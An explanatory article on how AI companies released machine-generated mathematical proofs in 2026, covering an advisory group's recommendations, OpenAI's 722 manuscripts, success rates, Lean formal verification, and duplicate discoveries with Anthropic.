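OpenAI's terms are also fairly generous. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI рассказала, как будет работать с независимой группой математиков* (Darth Sahara, 2026), the group's members may offer unsolicited advice, criticize the company publicly and change the group's membership without OpenAI's consent. However, they will not advise OpenAI on how to develop its internal mathematical models.

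So the group looks independent, but it is harder to tell whether it does any good. Jerome Buzzi, replying to Hairer's post, doubted it. He pointed out that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had wanted to meet academic standards, and he thought that mathematicians should focus on organizing themselves. He is right that the companies' problem was never ignorance of those standards. But AGMAI's recommendations are public, so anybody can hold a company to them, whereas employees would have given their advice in private.

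Hairer had anticipated most of the objections. He wrote that nine people can't represent a profession, that companies may ignore the advice, and that they will try to spin it for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because he had signed the medallists' declaration, which called on companies to help address the problem, and he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse to talk when one of them asked. He also thought a refusal would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites".

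The worry about publicity turned out to be justified. When OpenAI released its results in October, it said that it had drawn on the group's advice. The next day the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused the company of taking legitimacy from the group while ignoring the group's first request, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Even Aaronson, a sympathetic and well-informed reader, wrote that OpenAI had published "on the recommendation of its advisory group", which wrongly suggested that the group belonged to the company and had approved of the whole exercise. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group's members called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

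### The recommendations of 29 September

The group's first task was to tell OpenAI how to release the results it had announced. The group put a form online and got more than 600 replies in about a week. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people who fill in a form about AI and mathematics probably have stronger opinions than those who don't. The consultation was still much broader than any that a company had carried out.

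The group wants a mathematician who fully understands a paper to post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians have always done. The new rules are for results that nobody understands yet, not even the people who prompted the model.

The group wants companies to release such results "as soon as possible", though it set no deadline in September and only later asked for immediate release. Before publishing, a company should have its models search the literature and rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. It should cite earlier papers that contain the same ideas, even if its model found the ideas independently. Wood had complained that AI output "often includes plagiarism", and under this rule nobody has to decide whether the model copied. Because these steps delay release, the group says companies must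 do the best their models can manage, and mathematicians can improve the result afterward with the companies' support.

The group asks companies to put the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. Each paper should have a permanent identifier and a record of every change, and ideally readers should be able to comment. Without such a record, a company could quietly correct a mistake, and nobody could say what it had originally claimed. The group also asks companies not to treat mathematical results as marketing.

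For every result, the company should publish:

- the name of the model and the prompts
- a summary of the model's reasoning
- the time taken and the estimated cost of the computing

The group encourages companies to add the model's original, unedited output. Woit had proposed something similar after Navier–Stokes, but he also wanted companies to describe the training data, which AGMAI doesn't mention. A company could therefore follow all of these rules without saying whether its model had trained on other people's drafts, which was the most serious question in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

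The group wants formal proofs "as far as possible", together with the file that the Comparator program needs to confirm that the proof is of the right statement. If formalization would delay publication for long, the group wants the company to publish anyway and say exactly how much of the formal proof is finished, for instance everything except some standard theorems that everyone accepts.

The most useful recommendation for judging a model is that a company releasing many results at once should also publish a document explaining how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve. Readers could then calculate a success rate. But the company would decide which failures count as comparable, and problems tend to look easier after a model solves them and harder after it fails. Listing every problem attempted would avoid this, although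 competitors would also see what the company was working on.

Finally, the companies should pay for the work of understanding their results, in proportion to how important and complicated the results are. Existing nonprofits that know how to distribute grants should choose what to fund, rather than the companies or AGMAI, so that a company can't steer research towards its own theorems or pay only the people who praise them. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, a Spanish review, mentions fellowships and conferences as examples of what the money could fund.

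The recommendations are not binding. In October OpenAI followed them in part, publishing the number of problems it had attempted but keeping the papers in its own repository.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had drawn up another set of rules, the Leiden Declaration, a few months earlier. It asks authors to disclose their use of AI and reserves credit for people. Thousands of mathematicians have signed it. In June, Sloman (2026) described it in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* as an attempt to prevent AI from overpowering humans in mathematics.

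The Leiden rules work well for a mathematician who uses AI as a tool. She tells readers what the model did, puts her name on the paper and answers for it if it is wrong. AGMAI likewise says that authors should understand their arguments, verify them and take full responsibility. But nobody can do this when a company publishes hundreds of proofs that no person has understood. Naming an employee as the author would technically comply with the Leiden rule but mislead readers about who could answer their questions.

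The two sets of rules also call for different kinds of disclosure. A note in a paper that a model helped with the proof is enough for readers who want to know where the argument came from, but it doesn't help anyone measure the model, because failed attempts never become papers. AGMAI's document on failures is meant to supply the missing information.

### Should companies stop testing?

AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use. If companies stopped, most of the group's other recommendations would be unnecessary.

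The group objects to the model being private, but accepts using AI to solve the problems if everyone has the same chance to do it. Matteo Capucci (2026), a mathematician who liked the recommendations, summed up this part by saying that the companies would help mathematics more if they gave all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. Alonso wants to avoid a hierarchy in world science, with those who have the strongest models at the top. If thousands of mathematicians had received the model in September, they would have used it to prove many of the same theorems, but the person who got each proof would more often have known the subject well enough to explain the result and take responsibility for it.

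OpenAI answered that it needs such tests to build tools for scientists faster. That is a reason to test the models, but it doesn't explain why the tests have to consist of other people's open problems. A company could learn a good deal from questions like First Proof's without settling anything that somebody else is working on.

But such questions are becoming too easy for the best systems, which have already solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier and First Proof's third round. Companies may soon need unsolved problems to measure how much better their next models are.

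There is also a safety argument against the request. If a company does not test a model on hard problems before release, it finds out what the model can do at the same time as its customers, some of whom may want to attack computer systems. Mathematics is probably not the best way to look for dangerous abilities, but an unexpected leap in mathematics could be an early sign that a model has become much more capable in general, and it is better to learn that before the model is released.

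Stopping would also be hard to define and harder to police. Companies routinely train their models on mathematics, and outsiders can't tell whether a given run was training, a test or an attempt on a famous conjecture. A company that stopped would lose publicity to one that carried on in secret, which would leave mathematicians with even less information than they had in September.

For these reasons the request was unlikely to succeed. The group seems to have expected this, since it wrote its other recommendations for companies that would keep testing. Those are less demanding and easier to check. For example, anyone can see whether a company has published its prompts.

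## The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, fifteen days after it announced more than 100 solved problems, OpenAI published its proofs in 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they came from the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

The results vary widely in importance. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of about a hundred of them, includes a proof that five colours are not enough to paint the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always differ in colour. It also includes a 21-move win in a relative of noughts and crosses. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%). Gowers had thought a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things, but that can't explain most of these results.

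### How the model got the results

Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, one of OpenAI's public products. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion tokens, at least 6,500 times as many, so the October results did not depend on thousands of agents working together.

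Two results, a theorem about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer from this that the zeta proof needed much more than three hours of computing. A person also edited the zeta paper for readability. The zeta theorem, the most famous in the release, is therefore a poor example of what the model could do with one prompt.

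OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 results, less than 3%. The summaries are labelled "reasoning traces" in the files, a name Leech and colleagues consider wrong because they are compressed accounts of what the model tried.

The missing prompts matter because a prompt can contain a hint. "Prove this conjecture or refute it" is harder than "find a counterexample", and a sentence suggesting a method might give away the main idea. Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need. Researchers could apply the same measure to a model, but only if they could read the prompts.

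### A strip without zeros

The zeta paper is 199 pages long and proves that the zeta function has no zeros with a horizontal coordinate above 7/8, which tightens the limit on the error in counting primes. Apart from the well-understood exceptions, zeros come in pairs mirrored in the line at 1/2, so the proof also rules out zeros between 0 and 1/8. The two strips make up a quarter of the region where zeros could have been. Mathematicians could previously exclude only a sliver at the edge, which gets narrower higher up.

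The theorem also covers the related Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are divided among sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33, 43, the numbers that end in 3. It rules out for the first time a "Siegel zero", a hypothetical zero of one of these functions extremely close to 1. Such a zero would make primes much rarer than expected in some sequences and more common in others.

The result surprised experts more than the method did. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, using a new sieve, a technique for counting the numbers left after a series of exclusions. Four other papers in the release cite the theorem, and a follow-up from outside OpenAI appeared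 within weeks.

It was the best result of its kind for only 45 days. On 20 November, Aaronson learned that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which implies that all these zeros have real part 1/2.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a puzzle with many unknowns, each of which must receive one of a fixed set of labels. Every rule connects two unknowns, and the label of one determines the label of the other. Take three unknowns A, B and C with the labels 0, 1 and 2, and count in a circle so that 0 comes after 2. Suppose the rules are:

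- B is one more than A.
- C is one more than B.
- A is one more than C.

Setting A = 0, B = 1 and C = 2 satisfies all three. If the last rule instead requires A to be two more than C, going round the circle adds 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 steps, which doesn't lead back to the starting label, so no choice of labels can satisfy more than two of the rules.

When some choice of labels satisfies every rule, a computer can find it quickly. It guesses one label, uses the rules to work out all the others, and tries a different first label if it reaches a contradiction. This no longer works if even 1% of the rules have to fail, because the rules to ignore aren't known in advance.

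In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that no other fast method works either. He proposed that for any two small positive numbers ε and δ, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some choice satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from games in which no choice satisfies more than a share δ. If both numbers are 0.01, the task is to distinguish games in which at least 99% of the rules can be satisfied together from games in which at most 1% can. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most experts believe no such method exists.

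OpenAI's model proved this by turning a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into a unique game. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of logical conditions:

| 3SAT problem | Rules that the best labels satisfy |
|---|---|
| Has a solution | at least 1 − ε |
| Has no solution | at most δ |

Anyone who could quickly tell the two kinds of game apart could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

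Computer scientists cared about the conjecture because of its implications for more ordinary problems. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every road has a camera on at least one end. A simple method is to pick a road with no camera, put one at each end, and repeat until every road has one. The best plan must use at least one end of each road picked, so this method never needs more than twice as many cameras as the best plan. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any fixed factor below two, even 1.99, is NP-hard.

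The model also proved this limit and several others without using the conjecture. These results would hold even if the main proof had a mistake, which is unlikely because that proof comes with a Lean file.

The main proof uses a recursive construction that specialists had not seen before. Dana Moshkovitz found the paper very hard to read and told Aaronson that it was "some alien craziness". When she asked GPT-6 Astra for the exact claims about one part of the construction, it had to combine statements from all over the paper. But she also thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from the proof.

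### What the success rate was

OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted, so outsiders could calculate a success rate. In August, OpenAI's Noam Brown had said only that the company had tried other major problems without success, in a comment quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

The October rate depends on what counts as a success. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases:

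| Counted as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution or special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| Full solution only | about 234 | 5.9% |

Many problems have several papers, and the Unique Games result has at least four, so dividing the number of manuscripts by the number of problems gives an incorrect figure of 18%.

Even the 9.3% figure may compare groups of papers with individual problems. OpenAI sorted its papers into 372 "families", and a family can settle more than one well-known question. One family proves both the Harary–Hill and the Zarankiewicz formulas, which concern how many times lines must cross in a drawing of certain networks. If OpenAI counted these as two problems when it gave them to the model, it should count them as two successes.

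The earlier rate of 45% probably came from a much smaller set of problems. If it refers to the September announcement of more than 100 solutions, the model had tried roughly 220 problems by then. To reach the October totals, it would have solved about 270 of the next 3,780, or 7%. The rate could fall this far without any change in the model if OpenAI started with the problems it thought most promising. Matching the 45% to the September announcement is a guess, because Leech and colleagues don't say which problems the rate covers.

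The model seems to have done better on famous problems than on others. According to Leech and colleagues, it apparently solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. It can't have tried more than 500 of those, so it succeeded on at least 18% of the ones it tried, compared with about 8% or less of the others. The ranking is debatable, but the difference is large. This may be because famous problems have clearer statements and more published work to build on. OpenAI may also have used more computing power on them, as it seems to have done for the zeta function.

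### Why the number of tries matters

Repeated tries can hide a much lower success rate than the one in First Proof's pilot. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

A company could announce the one successful try and truthfully say that a single prompt produced the proof. Readers might then assume the model usually solves such problems, although it fails 98% of the time.

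Far fewer tries would be enough to change the meaning of OpenAI's total. With five tries per problem, the same model would solve

$$1-0.98^{5}\approx 9.6\%$$

of them, or about 384 out of 4,000. A model that succeeds 9.3% of the time and gets one try per problem would solve 372. The two totals are almost the same, even though one model is nearly five times as reliable as the other. "A single prompt to a single agent" describes how a successful paper came about, and doesn't by itself exclude earlier attempts at the same problem.

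Real tries are not independent, which limits the effect. If a problem needs an idea the model can't produce, a hundred tries will all fail. A 2% average could also mean that the model always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case repeating the test would solve no more problems. Only results from repeated tries on the same problems can distinguish these cases.

Including failures also raises the cost per result. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost $100 to $1,000, the total was $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results. This assumes one attempt per problem and that a failure costs as much as a success. A failure may cost more, since a model that hasn't found a proof can keep searching until somebody stops it. Even so, the total is no more than OpenAI's figure of several million dollars for the Navier–Stokes computing.

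To turn a count of solved problems into a measurement, a company would have to publish its full record of attempts, including the computing and human help used in the failed ones. It would also have to fix the list of problems before the first attempt and report when it gave up on a problem, who or what judged the solutions, and which version of the model made each attempt.

OpenAI's total is much less useful than a list of the problems would be. With the names of all 4,000, a specialist in algebra could check which of the problems she knows to be hard the model solved and which it failed. She could also see whether the list included many questions that nobody had seriously tried to answer. The total shows that the model doesn't solve nearly everything, but not what kinds of problems it fails to solve.

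### Checking 722 papers

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew on 7 October all failed because of one sign error. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean version. One concerned Weil classes on eight-dimensional spaces, a topic closely connected with the Hodge conjecture.

By 10 October, 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) had needed withdrawal or correction, including 14 that OpenAI had repaired. People had read only a small part of the material in four days, so this figure is not an error rate. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee points out that referees sometimes need years to check one long technical paper.

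Mistakes can also spread because the papers build on one another. One of the most important October papers proves that no computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions (y² = x³ − 2, for example, has the solution x = 3, y = 5). The proof depends on two other new results in the release, which no outsider had confirmed by 10 October. If either is wrong, the proof fails, even if someone has carefully checked its own 62 pages.

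Lee also asked a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the papers, and it called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". That is weak evidence of an error, because a model that can't follow a proof may call it nonsense. And Lee doesn't name the result, so readers can't check whether it had a Lean proof.

A Lean proof is the best evidence for most of the results that have one. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42% on 10 October. A month later, Xena counted around 45% of the papers as having "some Lean code". Some code is not always a complete proof, so the share with complete proofs may have grown by less than three percentage points, or not at all.

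One of the roughly 38 papers whose Lean code leaves out the main theorem claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean file proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena's author considers impressive, but not the conjecture itself. Xena's author has the impression that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formalizations. For about 250 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code at least states the main claim.

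Someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original. This is easy for the zeta theorem, because its statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function. An outsider has also repeated the Lean check for that theorem. Leech and colleagues found in October that nobody had confirmed the match for the release as a whole, and Xena reported in mid-November that people had still not done so systematically. The Xena author had no reason to expect such checks to fail.

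The next step is to run the code, which can be difficult when the proof is very large. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Although anybody can repeat such a check in principle, they may need help from the company that produced the proof.

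Bugs in Lean itself are a smaller worry than they were in the summer. AI agents are very good at finding weaknesses in software, including Lean's kernel, and Lean's developers published two reports on such bugs in August. Nine days after OpenAI's release, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command that rechecks a proof with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel cannot accept contradictory mathematics as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Another is a translation of that kernel into a different programming language, so a hidden fault in the first language's software is unlikely to affect both.

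A correct Lean file can still be of little use to mathematicians. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven Lean specialists respond to enthusiasts who want AI to formalize the whole subject as fast as possible. They like the goal but warn that doing it badly would waste resources at best and more likely do "lasting damage". Code that proves the right statement is enough for judging OpenAI's model, but mathematicians who want to build on the code also need definitions that fit together and that people can understand.

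### How far OpenAI followed the advice

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence had published its recommendations a week before the release. OpenAI said it had drawn on them, and its record is mixed:

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test advanced problems on models others can't use | Gave about 4,000 problems to an internal model | No |
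| Publish as soon as possible | Published a week after the advice, including papers dated 18 September | Mostly |
| Write readable papers and cite earlier work | Published papers that specialists found very hard to read, some with confusing citations | Poorly |
| Use a repository no AI company controls | Used its own, on the website GitHub | No |
| Give each paper an identifier and keep a record of changes | Added citation details and kept old versions public | Mostly |
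| Publish prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten | Barely |
| Report time and computing cost | Gave estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro use | Partly |
| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | Provided Lean code for less than half the papers | Partly |
| Explain the choice of problems and count the failures | Gave statistics on the number attempted | Partly |
| Pay for work on understanding the results | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes | Not yet |

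Publishing the remaining prompts should have been easy, since nearly every paper needed only one. OpenAI may have withheld them to keep competitors from learning how it instructs its models, though the ten prompts it published would already reveal a good deal about that.

Writing readable papers would have taken longer. A senior colleague of Lee's found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the proof. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". OpenAI has promised better citations and explanations in future releases. The group's advice allowed companies to improve papers after publication, so OpenAI could have published the Lean-checked results first and spent a few more weeks on the writing.

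OpenAI reduced the harm of using its own repository by recording the three withdrawals in a public history file, where readers could see what had changed and why. But the company could still alter or delete that file, so the group wanted someone else to keep it. OpenAI says it is looking for a host from the mathematical community.

The group had also asked companies not to use mathematics as marketing. Lee suspects that OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from the Navier–Stokes dispute and to support the idea that it is close to artificial general intelligence before it sells shares to the public. She offers these as possible motives and has no inside information.

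### The Association for Human Mathematics objects

The day after the release, the AHM rejected OpenAI's claim that it had advanced mathematics. It wrote that publishing more than 700 files at once was "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". Terence Tao reposted the statement as a guest post on his blog, where it reached many more readers.

The statement's best-known sentence was "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Many people mocked it on social media. Aaronson imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy receiving pages of strange formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a self-taught Indian mathematician, and asking him who had requested them. Aaronson added that the association speaks only for its members.

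Aaronson is right that anybody may try to solve an open problem. The association's claim that the release did not advance mathematics is hard to defend, because other mathematicians are already building on the zeta theorem. But the association also objected to how OpenAI published the manuscripts, and Aaronson partly agrees. He noted the day after the release that almost no human had understood any of the proofs, and he wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

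The comparison with Ramanujan also leaves out that Hardy could write back with questions, and that he brought Ramanujan to Cambridge, where they worked together for years. In October mathematicians had the papers but could not ask the model that wrote them what a step meant, or give it another problem. They could ask GPT-6 Astra, as Moshkovitz did, but Astra had to work out the meaning from the same text.

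OpenAI said on 6 October that it was working to release the model "responsibly" but gave no date. It does not appear to have released the model by early December 2026. If it releases a version later, outsiders will need to know whether it is the same model, because the o3 that OpenAI sold in April 2025 did much worse on FrontierMath than the one it had announced in December 2024.

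## Later proofs: early access and duplicate discovery

After the complaints about its 722 manuscripts, OpenAI changed how it published. On 26 October 2026 it announced three more results, in mathematics, computer science and physics, and released each in a different way. Anthropic announced one of the three results the same day, and in November the two companies again proved the same theorem.

### Focusing waves and turning needles

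The mathematical result is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture sets exact limits on how strongly, and for how long, any wave can focus, whatever its starting shape. For example, a spherical pulse of sound 1 centimetre thick that closes in on a point from a metre away becomes about 100 times as strong at the centre, but only for about a hundredth of the journey, so at a typical moment it is much weaker than at its peak.

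The conjecture implies another, named after Sōichi Kakeya, about sets that contain a needle of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume. In three dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture is that as the cubes used to cover the set shrink, the number needed grows nearly as fast as it would for a solid. With cubes a hundredth of a unit wide, covering a solid unit cube takes 100³, or a million, while covering a flat unit square takes 100², or 10,000.

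The Chinese news site DoNews (2026) outlines the history in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The proof's main new idea was an auxiliary differential equation.

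OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. It then asked outside experts how to organize work on the result. They advised it to publish the model's proof directly, as it had already done on 6 October, and it did so on 26 October. The proof therefore stayed private for only a week after passing Lean.

### Three results, three kinds of release

In OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". To turn them into understanding, it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to study the results. The shepherds recommended a different release for each:

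| Result | What OpenAI published on 26 October | Who organizes the study of it |
|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | Written proof and Lean files | Researchers themselves |
| Fast algorithm for 3-SAT | Written proof and Lean files | Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | Neither | Five physicists, who also decided when to release it |

"Raw data" fairly describes papers that specialists can hardly read, and considering who will explain them is an improvement on October. But scientists usually share raw data so that anyone can analyse it, which makes the comparison a poor reason for giving a proof to only five people.

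Researchers had the same objection. Many wanted the whole field to concentrate on checking the results and asked why OpenAI had added a barrier by picking the experts itself, according to IT Home's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Verge.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence asked OpenAI to release the result immediately. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon on 27 October, the group expressed great respect for the scientists involved but wanted "everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version. Since that was now finished, the group saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further". The passage doesn't name the result, but the group must have meant the Yang–Mills proof, because OpenAI had already published the other two.

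### Thirty days with the Yang–Mills proof

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that physicists now use to describe the forces inside atoms. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), a blog post by a former physicist, introduces the problem of whether the quantum version exists. Physicists calculate with it very successfully, but nobody had proved that the calculations describe a consistent mathematical object. One of the Millennium problems asks for such a proof, and also for a proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. OpenAI's model proved existence but did not prove the mass gap.

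OpenAI gave the proof to Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross, who chairs the committee, won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force. Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description of the Millennium problem. Witten belongs to the advisory group, whose view on release is the opposite of that of Jaffe's group. In 1993, Jaffe criticized Thurston for not publishing full proofs.

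The material came out in stages:

- On 3 November the committee was still checking that the Lean definitions matched the usual ones in physics and mathematics. It promised a day's notice before any release.
- On 5 November Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that the written proof, 1,147 pages long, would take longer than the Lean version.
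- On 10 November the Lean proof appeared, though part of the material was still missing, according to Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*.
- On 25 November the committee released everything else it had, 30 days after OpenAI's announcement.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee defended the delay. OpenAI had sent them an important claim that they had neither expected nor asked for, and they thought it their duty to check it before passing it on. A computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, they wrote, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which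 the proof passed. The physicists also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

This is good evidence that experts should check whether a formal statement is the right one, but weaker evidence that they should do so in private. The committee could have posted the files on the first day with a warning that nobody had assessed them, as it did with the last batch in November. Other specialists might then have noticed the weak theorem sooner.

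Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, like the few days that moderators of the preprint server arXiv take to examine a submission. But they concluded that the group that applies a policy should not also set it, and that physicists had not yet discussed such a policy. Until they do, the committee will release material without delay.

OpenAI could have published the proof itself at any time, but it left the decision to the committee and left the physicists to take much of the blame. Other researchers whose work on Yang–Mills the committee has received are in a simpler position, because they keep their papers and can publish whenever they like.

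### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The computer science result concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem OpenAI's model had used in its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A formula has n unknowns, each true or false, and each condition involves at most three of them, as in "x is true, or y is true, or z is false".

Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 unknowns. Better methods had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ, which is the same as 2 to the power 0.39n. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis says that for some fixed c above zero, no method can solve every 3-SAT formula in fewer than

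$$2^{cn}$$

steps, however large n becomes. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, points out that this concerns the worst case, so many practical formulas may be much easier. Hundreds of papers assumed the hypothesis in order to show that other problems are hard, and those papers lose that support if it is false.

Both companies' models found methods that take 2^(o(n)) steps, meaning that the exponent divided by n approaches zero as n grows. One such exponent is n/log₂ n. With 1,024 unknowns it is about 102, or 10% of n, and with about a million unknowns it is only 5% of n. An exponent like this falls below cn for every fixed positive c once n is large enough. The result doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because such a method can still be far slower than the methods computer scientists call fast.

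It doesn't give anyone a faster program either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated when OpenAI's algorithm stops trying every choice and starts to save time. The better of its two versions does so only for formulas with at least

$$2^{131071}$$

variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, a number with 81 digits.

Anthropic (2026) states in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper is in the Hexagon repository, where its text is labelled as mainly AI-generated, with "some parts" understood by humans. The label helps readers decide whom to ask about a difficult step.

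The companies' Lean proofs also drew criticism. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that AI models wrote its Lean proof and that other copies of those models reviewed it. Models also compared the formal proof with the printed one, and because copies of a model may overlook the same mistake, they could miss a difference between the two versions. The formal steps themselves don't depend on this review, since Lean's kernel checks each one mechanically.

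Novaknown also objects that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. It does, but the weaker bound is still below every 2^(cn), so it also refutes the hypothesis. Szeider read the formal statement and found it correct for that bound. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. These proofs are even better evidence, because the researchers had to understand the argument well enough to shorten it.

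Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams were natural choices to lead the study of OpenAI's proof, since two of them had proposed the hypothesis. They signed no secrecy agreement and took no payment. OpenAI published the proof at the same time, so their role gave them little control over others' access to it.

### The determinant and the permanent

The second theorem that both companies proved, VP ≠ VNP, compares two formulas for a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger grid, both formulas use every product that takes one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products.

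A shortcut makes determinants easy. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so a computer can turn most of the grid into zeros first. Take the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4):

| Rows | Determinant | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (3, 4) | 4 − 6 = −2 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| (1, 2) and (0, −2), after subtracting three times the first row from the second | −2 − 0 = −2 | −2 + 0 = −2 |

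The determinant is the same in both rows of the table, but the permanent differs. This shortcut gives the determinant of a 20-by-20 grid in only a few thousand multiplications.

In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix grows faster than n², n³ or any other fixed power of n. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate with polynomially many additions and multiplications. VNP is a class that contains VP, and the permanent is among its hardest members. Valiant's conjecture is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

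On 23 November Anthropic released an AI-written proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI followed with its own. Both proofs have Lean versions, according to Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The order of release doesn't show which model found a proof first.

### Why two companies got there together

Two companies solving the same famous problem within days looks like a strange coincidence, but a small calculation makes it less surprising. Suppose each company is going to solve a problem on a random day in the same 60-day period, and neither affects the other. The chance that their dates fall within ten days of each other is

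$$1-\left(\tfrac{50}{60}\right)^2\approx 0.31$$

So if both companies are trying the same problems with similar models, discoveries about a week apart need no special explanation. The same calculation gives about a 3% chance that the dates fall within one day of each other, and about a one in 900 chance that this happens with both of two problems. The 60 days are only an illustration, but these low probabilities suggest that the companies' release dates were not independent.

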